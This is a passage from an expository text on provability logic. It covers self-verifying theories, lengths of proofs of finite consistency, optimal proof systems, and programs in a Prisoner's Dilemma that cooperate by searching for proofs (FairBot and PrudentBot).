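He did this with definable cuts, the layers that reach large numbers in Parikh's theory of feasibility. Robinson arithmetic can define a range of numbers closed under addition, multiplication and smash. If we take "number" to mean "number in this range", the theorems of IΔ₀ with Ω₁ become theorems of Robinson arithmetic. Feasible arithmetic is therefore consistent if Robinson arithmetic is.

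The method doesn't justify exponentiation. In the layered construction, if x belongs to a new layer, 2ˣ belongs to the previous layer but not necessarily to the new one. Adding another layer doesn't help, because that layer isn't necessarily closed under exponentiation either.

### Theories that prove their own consistency

Dan Willard found theories weak enough to avoid Gödel's second theorem. His 1993 paper *Self-verifying axiom systems* describes consistent theories that prove their own consistency and prove more theorems of the form "every number has this checkable property" than PA does. They don't prove that any two numbers have a product.

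Using a version of the diagonal lemma, we can make any theory assert its own consistency by adding an axiom that expresses "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from the other axioms together with this sentence". By Gödel's second theorem, the resulting theory is usually inconsistent. Willard (2001), in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, showed how to choose the other axioms so that it remains consistent.

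His theories use subtraction and division instead of addition and multiplication. Neither operation produces a number larger than its largest input. One can still express many facts about products in terms of division, without claiming that the products always exist.

This can block Gödel's argument at the distribution condition, which requires joining a proof of φ → χ to a proof of φ. The joined proof has about as many symbols as the two together, so its code is roughly the product of their codes. A theory that can't prove the product exists may be unable to prove that the joined proof exists.

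How much arithmetic must such a theory give up? That depends on which proofs its consistency statement covers:

| Operations that always have a value | What the theory can prove about its own consistency |
|---|---|
| Subtraction and division, but not even adding one | no contradiction has an ordinary proof (Willard) |
| Adding one | not this, if the theory also proves PA's basic theorems about subtraction and division (Solovay) |
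| Addition, but not multiplication | no contradiction has a proof without the cut rule (Willard) |
| Addition and multiplication, with the axioms of Robinson arithmetic | not that no contradiction has an ordinary proof (Pudlák) |

Layers help explain why Gödel's argument already applies when a range of numbers is closed only under adding one. Within that range, we can define a smaller one closed under addition and multiplication, and carry out the argument there. This construction relies on lemmas, so proofs without the cut rule can't use it efficiently.

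PA proves that one can always eliminate the cut rule, so the distinction between the two kinds of consistency disappears there. Pudlák notes that the distinction remains in bounded arithmetic, because these theories cannot prove that the much longer proofs without the cut rule always exist. Willard reports that, as a consequence, IΔ₀ does not prove that Robinson arithmetic is consistent, even with exponentiation added. Adding the function that gives towers of 2s produces a theory that proves IΔ₀ itself is consistent.

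In *An exploration of the partial respects in which an axiom system …* (2005), Willard extended the result for theories with addition. He allowed some use of modus ponens, but essentially only for formulas with a single block of unbounded quantifiers of the same kind.

A limit similar to Löb's theorem also applies to these theories. Willard proved that a consistent theory with PA's basic theorems about subtraction and division cannot prove □φ → φ for every sentence φ of the form "all numbers have this checkable property", even if the theory does not prove that addition, multiplication and adding one always have values. His theories instead prove the weaker principle that if φ is provable, then φ holds for all numbers up to any x that is not too close to a possible largest number. In one version, there must be at least two numbers above x. This restriction makes no difference when φ is 0 =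 1, so the principle still implies consistency.

Willard acknowledged that the theories are awkward. He offered them as a partial answer to the question of how people can trust their own reasoning when no conventional theory proves its own consistency. But a self-verifying theory gives us little independent reason to trust it, because it proves its consistency from an axiom designed for that purpose. Our reason to believe the axiom is Willard's consistency proof, which uses ordinary mathematics.

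## 1979 to 2017: how long a theory's proof of its own consistency up to n must be

Willard's theories prove their own consistency but lack a good deal of arithmetic. PA and its extensions keep that arithmetic, and each such theory T still proves, for each particular n, the sentence Con_T(n), which states that no proof in T with at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. In an unpublished manuscript of 1979, Harvey Friedman asked how long these proofs must be. According to Pudlák's survey *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016, revised 2017), Friedman proved that they need at least n^ε symbols for some constant ε > 0, and asked whether a polynomial number of symbols is enough. Pudlák showed in 1986 that it is, although one would expect the opposite by analogy with Gödel's second theorem.

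### A lower bound from Gödel's argument

The lower bound uses a sentence δₙ that expresses "I have no proof in T with at most n symbols". It resembles the googolplex sentence γ, except that we now count the symbols in every step. T proves

δₙ ↔ ¬□ₙδₙ,

and this proof is very short compared with n, because n occurs in it only as a binary numeral.

We also need to know what it costs T to confirm that a short proof exists. Suppose that whenever a sentence has a proof of at most n symbols, T can prove this fact in at most h(n) symbols, where h is a polynomial. The argument then runs as follows:

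1. Suppose δₙ had a proof of at most n symbols. Then T would prove □ₙδₙ in at most h(n) symbols.
2. Since □ₙδₙ implies ¬δₙ, T would have a contradiction whose length m is about h(n), up to a constant factor.
3. T is consistent, so δₙ has no proof of at most n symbols.
4. T can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself, for all n at once. So it has a very short proof of Con_T(m) → δₙ.
5. If Con_T(m) had a proof with noticeably fewer than n symbols, modus ponens would give a proof of δₙ with at most n symbols, which step 3 rules out.

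So the shortest proof of Con_T(m) has at least about n symbols, where m is about h(n). If h(n) is n², this lower bound is about √m.

A tighter bound on h gives a stronger result. In *774: Goedel's Second*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Friedman (2017) recalls that in 1979 he took h to be squaring and applied it twice, which gave a lower bound of only n^(1/4). Applying it once gives n^(1/2). He had since realised that h(n) is probably much closer to n, perhaps n times a logarithmic factor, and suspected that Pudlák had worked this out. Pudlák had indeed raised the lower bound to a constant times n/(log n)² in 1987.

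Gödel's second theorem follows from any of these bounds. If T proved "for all n, Con_T(n)", we could substitute the binary numeral for any n and get a proof of Con_T(n) with only about log n symbols, fewer than the bounds allow for large n. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) gives this derivation for theories that contain Buss's S¹₂ and have finitely many axioms. Pudlák calls it a roundabout way to prove Gödel's theorem, but he used similar estimates to prove a new result in 1990. He showed that S₂, which combines all of Buss's theories of bounded arithmetic, does not prove a restricted form of the consistency of S¹₂.

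### Short definitions of truth

A proof that checks every string of up to n symbols is exponentially long in n. Pudlák's polynomial proof instead adapts the usual informal argument that PA is consistent: the axioms are true, the rules preserve truth, and 0 = 1 is false.

PA cannot carry out this argument for all proofs at once because, as Alfred Tarski proved, no formula of PA defines truth for all sentences of PA. But a proof with at most n symbols contains only formulas with at most n symbols, and PA can define truth for those.

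We define truth in stages, according to the depth of a formula, which measures how deeply its connectives and quantifiers are nested. An equation has depth 0. Once we have defined truth for formulas of depth d, we can define it for depth d + 1. For example, A → B is true if A is not true or B is true, and "for all x, A(x)" is true if A(x) is true for every value of x. The rewriting method that keeps the formulas for definable cuts short also keeps these definitions short. Pudlák shows that the definitions have polynomial length, and that T can prove in polynomial length that they satisfy the rules for connectives and quantifiers.

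With truth defined for formulas of depth up to n, the proof of Con_T(n) goes like this:

1. Prove that each axiom of T is true, as far as axioms of this depth are concerned.
2. Prove that the rules preserve truth for formulas of this depth.
3. Let ψ(x) mean "in every proof with at most x symbols and depth at most n, all the formulas are true". Derive ψ(0) and "if ψ(x), then ψ(x + 1)" from steps 1 and 2.
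4. Derive ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on up to ψ(n).
5. Conclude that no proof of at most n symbols ends in 0 = 1, which is not true.

Step 4 has n stages, each of polynomial length, so the whole proof has polynomial length. The proof doesn't use induction, so it works even in theories with very little induction. Verbrugge's small reflection principle, whose proof also relied on an efficient definition of truth, is more general than consistency because Con_T(n) is the case of □ₙφ → φ where φ is ⊥.

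The method requires T to be sequential, which means roughly that T can code any finite sequence of its objects. Even very weak theories of numbers or sets can do this. If T has finitely many axioms, step 1 is a finite task. Pudlák also handled theories whose infinitely many axioms come from suitable schemas, including PA and ZF.

Fedor Pakhomov raised the possibility that the polynomial bound may fail for other infinite lists of axioms. Take a theory S and a much stronger theory T. For every number N, add to S the axiom "N does not code a proof of a contradiction in T". S already proves each of these axioms, with a proof of polynomial length, so the enlarged theory S′ has the same theorems as S. But to show that S′ has no short contradiction, one must in effect show that T has none. Pudlák proved that if a conjecture of his is true, we can choose T so that S′ has no polynomial-length proofs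 of Con_S′(n). Whether a theory has polynomial-length proofs of its own consistency up to n may therefore depend on how we write down its axioms.

### Can a theory check itself within its own budget?

In 1987 Pudlák also reduced the upper bound to a constant times n for sequential theories with finitely many axioms. There were three savings:

- The required facts about truth for formulas of depth d have proofs of only about d² symbols.
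- Any contradiction with n symbols can be converted into one whose formulas have depth at most about √n. It is therefore enough to define truth up to that depth, which costs about (√n)² = n symbols.
- Definable cuts make it possible to reach ψ(n) without going through all the smaller numbers.

Both of the 1987 bounds are for a proof system with an extra rule due to Rosser. After a step proving that something with a certain property exists, the rule allows the next step to name one such thing, as when a mathematician writes "let c be such a number". Later steps can use c without repeating the property. This seems to make some proofs shorter, but Pudlák could not prove that it does.

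For these theories and this proof system, then, the shortest proof of Con_T(n) has between

c · n/(log n)² and C · n

symbols, for some constants c and C. This doesn't settle whether there is a proof with at most n symbols. The lower bound is less than n for large n, so it doesn't exclude one, and the upper bound guarantees one only if C is at most 1. Friedman was especially interested in actual numbers for formal systems close to mathematical practice. He had tried to obtain some in 1979, and in 2017 he still described their status as "rather unclear". Exact lengths can matter in games between programs that search for proofs, where Duclaux and colleagues had to make some outcomes conditional on an open question about proof length.

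A reasoner with a budget of k symbols per proof can prove its theory consistent up to about k/C, but not much further than k(log k)²/c. If c and C were both 1, a budget of a million symbols would be enough to prove consistency up to a million, but not beyond about 900 million. The reasoner can therefore rule out contradictions up to roughly the length of proof it can handle, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

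T's own proof of Con_T(n) is not independent evidence that T is safe to use, because an inconsistent T would prove Con_T(n) along with every other sentence. Pudlák makes the same point about full consistency, saying that a proof of it would be useless in a theory we didn't already believe to be consistent. He thinks the important consequence of Gödel's theorem is that no single theory proves the consistency of all other consistent theories.

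We know less about the number of steps. Pudlák's *On the length of proofs of finitistic consistency statements in first order theories* (1986) mentions an idea of Krajíček's for showing that a proof of Con_T(n) contains at least a constant times log n formulas. Buss considers the corresponding sentence that no proof of a contradiction has at most n steps. It too has a proof of polynomial length, which is surprising because infinitely many proofs have at most n steps. Buss lists as an open problem whether a proof of this sentence needs at least n^ε steps in theories like PA. The answer can depend on the formulation, since such a lower bound can fail if every true equation giving the sum or product of two numerals is an axiom.

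### What the axiom "T is consistent" saves

If we add the axiom ¬□⊥ to T, or equivalently "for all n, Con_T(n)", we can prove Con_T(n) by substituting a binary numeral for n. This proof takes about log n symbols plus a constant. The table illustrates how the growth rates compare at n = 1,000,000. It sets all constants to 1 and ignores the fixed length of the formula for Con_T, so its values are not the lengths of actual proofs.

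| Proof of Con_T(n) | Growth rate | Value at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| In T with the axiom ¬□⊥ | log n | 20 |
| In T, Friedman's lower bound of 1979 | n^(1/4) | 32 |
| In T, lower bound if h is squaring and is applied once | n^(1/2) | 1,000 |
| In T, Pudlák's lower bound of 1987 | n/(log n)² | 2,500 |
| In T, Pudlák's upper bound of 1987 | n | 1,000,000 |
| In T, checking every string over 20 symbols | 20ⁿ | 10¹³⁰¹⁰³⁰ |

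For larger n, the difference determines whether anyone could write the proof down. In an online discussion about how one might have convinced Edward Nelson that PA is consistent, Timothy Chow considered the sentence that no proof in PA with fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols ends in 0 = 1. Urquhart (2018), in *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, replied with Pudlák's lower bound of n/(log n)². Since 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰¹ and its logarithm is 1,000, the bound is about 10²⁹⁵ symbols, again ignoring the constant. With PA's consistency as an axiom, the part of the proof that depends on n has only about 1,000 symbols, but someone who shares Nelson's doubts would not accept that axiom.

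The speedup on the sentences Con_T(n) is roughly exponential. Replacing n with f(n), where f is a fast-growing computable function that T proves total, gives a larger speedup. Pudlák shows that for some δ > 0, every proof of Con_T(f(n)) in T has at least f(n)^δ symbols, while T with the added axiom ¬□⊥ has a proof of only about log n symbols. T itself can also prove in about log n symbols that Con_T(f(n)) is *provable*, for the same reason that PA has a short proof of □γ.

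Unlike the Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski theorem, this result gives explicit sentences and short proofs of them. But it is less general, because it covers only functions that T proves total and only extensions that prove the consistency of T.

The lower bound also implies a stronger form of Gödel's second theorem. T cannot prove its own consistency even for just the lengths in a definable cut, one of the ranges that layered proofs use to reach large numbers. For any cut in T, T can prove in about (log n)² symbols that n belongs to it. If T also proved Con_T(x) for every x in the cut, it could prove Con_T(n) in about (log n)² symbols, which is less than n^ε for large n and so contradicts the lower bound.

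### Two set theories with the same theorems about sets

One theory can prove another consistent on a definable cut, even when the two agree on everything they can both express. ZF, which here includes the axiom of choice, has variables only for sets. Gödel–Bernays set theory (GB) also has variables for classes, collections that may be too large to be sets, such as the collection of all sets. GB proves exactly the same sentences about sets as ZF, and therefore the same arithmetic, since numbers can be represented as sets. In particular, GB does not prove that ZF is consistent.

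Nevertheless, Solovay found a definable cut in GB such that GB proves Con_ZF(x) for every x in the cut. In outline, a class can record which formulas with at most x symbols are true of which sets. GB proves that there is such a class for x = 0, and that if there is one for x, there is one for x + 1. The numbers x for which such a class exists therefore form a definable cut. GB cannot prove that the cut contains every number, because GB has no induction for formulas that quantify over classes. For any x in the cut, GB can use the class to prove that every ZF proof with at most x symbols has a true conclusion, so none of them ends in a contradiction.

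Let 2ₙ be a tower of n 2s. By the layered method of Parikh's feasible numbers, GB can prove in about n² symbols that 2ₙ belongs to Solovay's cut, so it also proves Con_ZF(2ₙ) in about n² symbols. Every ZF proof of Con_ZF(2ₙ) has at least (2ₙ)^ε symbols, so no fixed number of exponentials can bound the increase in proof length from GB to ZF.

In 1990 Solovay proved a matching upper bound. If GB proves a sentence about sets in ℓ symbols, then ZF has a proof whose length is at most a tower of 2s of height proportional to √ℓ. This bound is enormous but computable. The Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski theorem rules out any computable bound when a new axiom adds theorems in the same language, but it doesn't apply here because GB adds no theorems about sets. Two reasoners, one using GB and the other ZF, would agree about sets if they had unlimited time, but they can differ greatly in what they prove with the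 same limited resources.

Daoud and Pakhomov observe in *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields* that when two theories can express both addition and multiplication, usually either their proofs have the same length up to a polynomial, or no fixed number of exponentials bounds the speedup. They found natural exceptions in two weaker settings: Presburger arithmetic, which is about addition alone, and the theory of real closed fields, which is about the real numbers. Each theory has one axiomatisation with a full schema, such as induction for all formulas, and another that avoids formulas with arbitrarily many nested quantifiers. Both axiomatisations prove the same theorems, but the full schema shortens some proofs at least double-exponentially. Known algorithms for deciding these theories give an upper bound on this speedup with a fixed number of exponentials.

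### Proving that a stronger theory is consistent up to n

Since T can prove its own consistency up to n in polynomial length, Friedman's question doesn't yield an incompleteness theorem for polynomial-length proofs. Pudlák thinks we should look for one by asking about a stronger theory. His main conjecture, which he calls CON^N, is:

For every theory S there is a consistent theory T such that no polynomial in n bounds the length of the shortest proof in S of Con_T(n).

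All the theories here contain S¹₂ and have axioms that a polynomial-time algorithm can recognise. The conjecture implies that no single theory has short proofs of the consistency of all the others up to n, which corresponds to the consequence of Gödel's theorem that Pudlák considers important. He would call the conjecture the finite Gödel theorem if somebody proved it, although he grants that Friedman's lower bound also has a claim to that name.

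Pudlák conjectures that S has no polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n) if T is strong enough to prove S consistent. In particular, this would hold when T is S with the added axiom that S is consistent, provided this T is consistent.

He draws the line there because short proofs of this kind combine. If R has polynomial-length proofs of Con_S(n), and S has polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n), then R has polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n). So if every theory had polynomial-length proofs of finite consistency for the theory obtained by adding its own consistency, then every theory would also have them for the theory obtained by adding consistency any fixed number of times.

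It isn't enough for T to prove just one more true sentence than S. For any finitely axiomatised sequential theory S, Hrubeš constructed a true sentence φ that S does not prove, although S has polynomial-length proofs of Con_{S+φ}(n). In a simplified version, φ expresses "if I have a proof in S, then ¬φ has a proof in S that is at most exponentially longer". To verify that S + φ is consistent up to n, S has to show that ¬φ has no proof of about n symbols:

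1. S checks that φ has no proof with fewer than log n symbols. There are only about n candidates, so this takes polynomial length.
2. Suppose ¬φ had a proof of at most n symbols. Any proof of φ has at least log n symbols, and n is at most exponentially larger than that. So φ would be true.
3. S can turn this reasoning into a proof of φ of polynomial length. Together with the proof of ¬φ, it would give a contradiction in S of polynomial length.
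4. By Pudlák's upper bound, S can prove in polynomial length that it has no contradiction that short. So ¬φ has no proof of at most n symbols.

Hrubeš designed this sentence for the purpose, but *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) gives a less artificial example. PA doesn't prove slow consistency, a weakened form of the statement that PA is consistent. But when slow consistency is added to PA as an axiom, PA alone has polynomial-length proofs of the resulting theory's finite consistency. This doesn't refute Pudlák's conjecture, because slow consistency is too weak to imply the ordinary consistency of PA.

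### Optimal proof systems, NP and coNP

There is a good reason why nobody has proved CON^N, and it involves propositional proof systems. A propositional proof system, as Cook and Robert Reckhow defined it, is any polynomial-time method of checking proofs that accepts a proof for every tautology and for nothing else. Frege systems are examples, and PA becomes one if we count a PA proof of "τ is a tautology" as a proof of τ. A system P is length-optimal if, for every system Q, there is a polynomial p such that each tautology with a Q-proof of n symbols has a P-proof of at most p(n) symbols.

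Krajíček and Pudlák proved in 1989 that CON^N holds exactly when no length-optimal system exists. For one direction, suppose CON^N is false, so some theory S has polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n) for every consistent T. We use S as a propositional proof system and compare it with an arbitrary system Q. Let T be a consistent theory that proves that Q accepts only tautologies, and suppose τ has a Q-proof of n symbols.

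1. T can check the Q-proof, so it proves "τ is a tautology" in polynomial length.
2. If some assignment of truth values made τ false, T could check that too, and would therefore have a contradiction of polynomial length.
3. S can carry out the reasoning in step 2, and by assumption it proves in polynomial length that T has no contradiction that short.
4. So S proves in polynomial length that τ is a tautology.

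S is therefore length-optimal. For the other direction, P is a length-optimal system and S is a theory that proves P accepts only tautologies. Con_T(n) translates into a tautology of polynomial size, and a system that adopts these tautologies as axioms has short proofs of them. Since P is length-optimal, it has short proofs of them too, and so does S.

Cook and Reckhow proved that NP = coNP exactly when some system has polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies. Such a system would be length-optimal, so a proof of CON^N would show that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP. Nobody knows whether the converse holds, since there might be a length-optimal system in which some tautologies have only very long proofs. A refutation of CON^N would therefore leave open whether NP = coNP and whether P = NP.

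CON^N is about whether short proofs exist. Pudlák also considers the weaker conjecture that for every S there is a T such that no polynomial-time algorithm, given n, constructs a proof of Con_T(n) in S. This could hold even if short proofs exist, because a program might not be able to find them quickly. The weaker conjecture would still imply P ≠ NP, but it is not known to imply NP ≠ coNP.

Pudlák admits that there is no formal evidence for these conjectures, but he gives two informal arguments. First, any of these theories can serve as a propositional proof system, as PA did above, and it seems plausible that stronger theories have shorter proofs of some tautologies. Since there is no limit to the strength of theories, there is probably no best proof system. Second, experience with particular proof systems suggests that allowing more expressive formulas usually makes proofs shorter, and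 researchers have proved this for some weak systems. He sees no limit to how expressive formulas can become, so he expects no limit to how efficient proof systems can be.

He makes a similar conjecture about search problems whose solutions always exist and are easy to check, such as finding a proper factor of a number that fails a primality test. The conjecture is that, for every theory, some such problem cannot be reduced in polynomial time to any problem that the theory proves always has a solution. This is equivalent to saying that no search problem of this kind is hardest. He did not know whether this conjecture implies the one about consistency, or vice versa. *New relations and separations of conjectures about incompleteness in the finite domain* (2019) compared them further.

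### Work in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have restated the conjectures and drawn consequences from them, but have not proved or refuted them. *Adversarial Problems and the Limits of Uniform Resolution* (2025) takes a theory S with finitely many axioms and adds the axiom that S is consistent. The extended theory is consistent exactly when S does not refute its own consistency. A consistent S doesn't prove its own consistency either, so the statements that the extended theory has no proof of a contradiction up to length n are about whether proofs of bounded length leave S's consistency undecided. The paper presents as a conjecture that S has no proofs of these statements with length polynomial in n.

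Two 2026 papers use Busy Beaver numbers to describe how strong T must be. BB(k) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with k states can run on an empty tape before halting. If we knew BB(k), we could tell whether a given k-state machine halts on an empty tape by running it for that many steps. For large enough k, one of these machines searches for a contradiction in S. True axioms about BB(k) can therefore settle the consistency of stronger theories as k increases.

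*Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories* (2026) uses such axioms to characterise when no length-optimal proof system exists. Let U_k be S¹₂ plus an axiom stating that exponentiation is total and a true sentence about BB(k). *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) shows that if no optimal system exists, then for every propositional proof system P there is a number K such that, for each k ≥ K, P has no polynomial-size proofs of the tautologies expressing the consistency of U_k up to n. Because K depends on P, the theorem does not give a single family of tautologies that is hard for every system.

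*A Proposed Characterization of p-Simulation Between Theories* (2025) considers a bolder conjecture, that whenever S has no polynomial-length proofs of Con_{S+φ}(n), its shortest proofs have at least 2^((1−ε)n) symbols. This cannot hold for every n, because we could add Con_{S+φ}(1,000) to S as an axiom, and all the cases up to 1,000 would then have short proofs. Restricting the conjecture to sufficiently large n avoids this counterexample, but it isn't clear how large n must be. The same problem arises for CON^N. Even if it were proved, a reasoner limited to a million symbols could not use it to determine which consistency statements have no proof within that limit.

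## 2013 and 2014: programs that cooperate because each can prove the other will

If a program acts on the proofs it finds, its behavior can depend on whether a short proof exists. In April 2013, researchers at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop in Berkeley began to study programs that play a game and choose their moves by searching for proofs about their opponents.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

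In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. In the standard analysis of a one-shot game, where the players meet only once, both defect and get 1 point each, although they would have got 2 each by cooperating.

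The game changes if the players are programs that can read each other's code before they move. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives the example of two programmers who must each decide whether to open private disk space to the public. Each submits a program, and a computer runs both. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither programmer could do better by changing only their own program.

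Tennenholtz's program compares its own text with its opponent's, cooperates if they are identical, and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate and get 2 each. A player who submits a different program against it meets defection and gets at most 1, so mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium.

The same device supports many other outcomes. Suppose the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates with probability 2/3. On average the first gets 4/3 and the second 7/3. Both could submit a program that follows this arrangement against an exact copy of itself and defects against everything else. This is also an equilibrium, because a player who submits a different program gets at most 1. Tennenholtz proved that, in any game, a combination of average payoffs can be reached in a program equilibrium exactly when some choice of strategies produces it and each player gets at least the lowest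 average payoff the others could hold that player to.

R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had already described the program in the 1980s. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot, because it cooperates only within a clique of identical programs. An extra space in one copy would make both defect. Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory, so the two programs would not have cooperated with each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) calls this equilibrium brittle because it requires the programs to be identical.

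A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable opponents, but would have to anticipate all of them. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, so neither ever finishes.

### FairBot

FairBot instead searches for a proof. Given an opponent X, it cooperates if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. The diagonal lemma allows this definition to refer to FairBot itself.

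What happens when two FairBots meet? If both cooperate, each has a proof to find. If both defect, there is no proof to find, and that also fits the definition. Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft of 2012 that they cooperate. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". Barasz and colleagues give this proof:

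| Line | Theorem of PA | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □B → A | the first FairBot's code |
| 2 | □A → B | the second FairBot's code |
| 3 | □(A and B) → (□A and □B) | a proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each |
| 4 | □(A and B) → (A and B) | from 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | A and B | Löb's theorem, applied to 4 |

Since PA proves both A and B, each FairBot finds the proof it searches for and cooperates. The argument depends only on what the programs do, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate.

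The two FairBots can even use theories that contradict each other. Suppose one searches for proofs in PA with the added axiom ¬□⊥, and the other in PA with the added axiom □⊥. Any proof in PA is also a proof in both extensions, so lines 1 and 2 remain theorems of PA when □ means provability in PA. The rest of the argument is unchanged.

Two copies of FairBot cooperate rather than defect because FairBot needs a proof in order to cooperate. A program that defects if it can prove its opponent defects, and cooperates otherwise, sounds more generous, but two copies of it defect against each other. PA proves that if their mutual defection is provable, they both defect, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that they both defect, and they do.

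### Why nobody can exploit FairBot

A program is unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, meaning that everything PA proves is true. FairBot cooperates with X only when PA proves that X cooperates with it, so X does cooperate. Levine points out that PA only needs to be sound about the outputs of these programs.

A FairBot that relies on a consistent theory can still be exploited. PA with the false axiom □⊥ is consistent, by Gödel's second theorem. An opponent that cooperates exactly when PA proves a contradiction always defects, but PA with this axiom proves that it cooperates. A FairBot relying on that theory would cooperate and get 0.

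Two FairBots using a sound theory are therefore in program equilibrium, a result that *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out in an appendix. Each gets 2. If one programmer switches to another program, the remaining FairBot cooperates only if the new program does too, so the new program gets 2 if FairBot cooperates and at most 1 if it defects.

### PrudentBot and its stronger theory

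FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, and so scores 2 when it could have scored 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues argue that decency doesn't require this, because many things in the world act like CooperateBot without deserving any consideration. In their deliberately silly example, a cold virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, and nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting friends.

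They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with X if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with the added axiom ¬□⊥. The second condition excludes CooperateBot, which cooperates even with DefectBot. PrudentBot needs a stronger theory than FairBot does because this condition must still admit FairBot.

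FairBot defects against DefectBot because it searches for a proof that DefectBot cooperates and finds none. Proving that FairBot defects requires proving that this search fails, which PA cannot do because it never proves that a sentence is unprovable. PA does prove that DefectBot defects, so it would be inconsistent if it also proved that DefectBot cooperates. PA+1 can prove that the search fails because its axiom ¬□⊥ rules out that inconsistency.

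PA can check the proof in PA+1, so it proves that FairBot meets PrudentBot's second condition. That leaves the first condition, under which PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot if PA proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot. FairBot uses the same rule, so the two programs are in the same position as two FairBots, and Löb's theorem again gives cooperation. The same argument works for two PrudentBots, because PA+1 also proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, two copies would defect against each other.

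| Opponent | What CliqueBot does | What FairBot does | What PrudentBot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | defects | cooperates | defects |
| DefectBot | defects | defects | defects |
| CliqueBot | cooperates if the code is identical | defects | defects |
| FairBot | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| PrudentBot | defects | cooperates | cooperates |

PrudentBot's move depends partly on what can be proved about the opponent's move against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues proved that PrudentBot cannot be matched by a simpler program whose move depends only on what PA proves about the opponent's move against that program. If PA proves that such a program cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates back. The program must then treat FairBot the same as CooperateBot, which also provably cooperates with it.

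No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of a program's code. A family of programs called WaitFairBot poses a less contrived difficulty. Let PA+2 be PA+1 with an added axiom stating that PA+1 is consistent, and define PA+3 and so on in the same way. WaitFairBot number K cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. Proving that WaitFairBot cooperates therefore requires proving that PA+K is consistent, which takes a theory stronger than PA+K. An opponent whose theory is too weak to prove this never finds the proof it needs. So the strength of a program's theory limits which opponents it can cooperate with, even when there is no limit on proof length.

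### Agents that nobody can run

FairBot's search has no limit on proof length, so it eventually finds a proof if one exists. There is no proof that DefectBot will cooperate, so FairBot would have to look through infinitely many proofs before defecting, which no computer can do. Critch complained in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3* that the "agents" of the 2014 paper were not algorithms but non-computable mathematical functions.

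Barasz and colleagues treated their agents as formulas of arithmetic. Two of the authors wrote a program that uses the laws of provability in GL to calculate how two such agents would act against each other. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) describes the agents as programs that consult an oracle, an imaginary device that always correctly reports whether a sentence is provable. Both papers justified this simplification by claiming that all their theorems would also hold for programs with a limited search, given the right limits. They cited bounded variants of Löb's theorem that were "well-known among logicians", but did not work out the proofs.

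FairBot_k, the version one can run, tests every proof of at most k symbols and defects if none shows that its opponent cooperates. One might expect two copies of it to defect against each other. The direct way to prove what the opponent does is to trace its run, but that run tests every string of up to k symbols, so a record of it would be far longer than k symbols. Both searches would therefore seem to end without a proof.

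The proof for unlimited FairBots doesn't refute this expectation. Let S be the sentence "FairBot_k cooperates with its copy". The code of FairBot_k implies □_k S → S, because the program finds any proof of S within its budget and then cooperates. Löb's theorem requires the stronger implication □S → S. Critch observed, for a budget of 10¹⁰⁰, that the code gives no reason to believe this, since the only proof of S might be too long for the program to find.

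### The argument for two limits

People who discussed FairBot online had noticed the same gap, and one of them gave a reason to doubt that S was true at all. PA also proves □_k ¬S → ¬S. FairBot_k always halts, so PA can establish which of S and ¬S holds by tracing the run:

1. If ¬S is true, PA proves it by the trace, and the implication follows.
2. If S is true, ¬S has no proof within k symbols, because PA is consistent. PA can confirm this by checking every string, and the implication again follows.

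So PA proves both □_k S → S and □_k ¬S → ¬S. If a bounded Löb's theorem required only that PA prove such an implication, PA would prove both S and ¬S.

The first implication has a short proof because it follows from the program's code, in which k appears only as a numeral. The proof of the second seems to need a long check. Verbrugge's small reflection principle suggests that a proof of length polynomial in k would be enough, but this can still be more than k symbols.

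The reply in that discussion was that a bounded theorem needs two separate limits. One is the limit k on the proofs of S that the program searches for, and the other is on the length of the proof of □_k S → S. If that proof is short enough compared with k, S should be provable.

To prove this, the contributors proposed changing the self-referential sentence in Löb's proof. In place of ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), they used a sentence with its own limit m, much smaller than k:

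ψ ↔ (□_m ψ → S).

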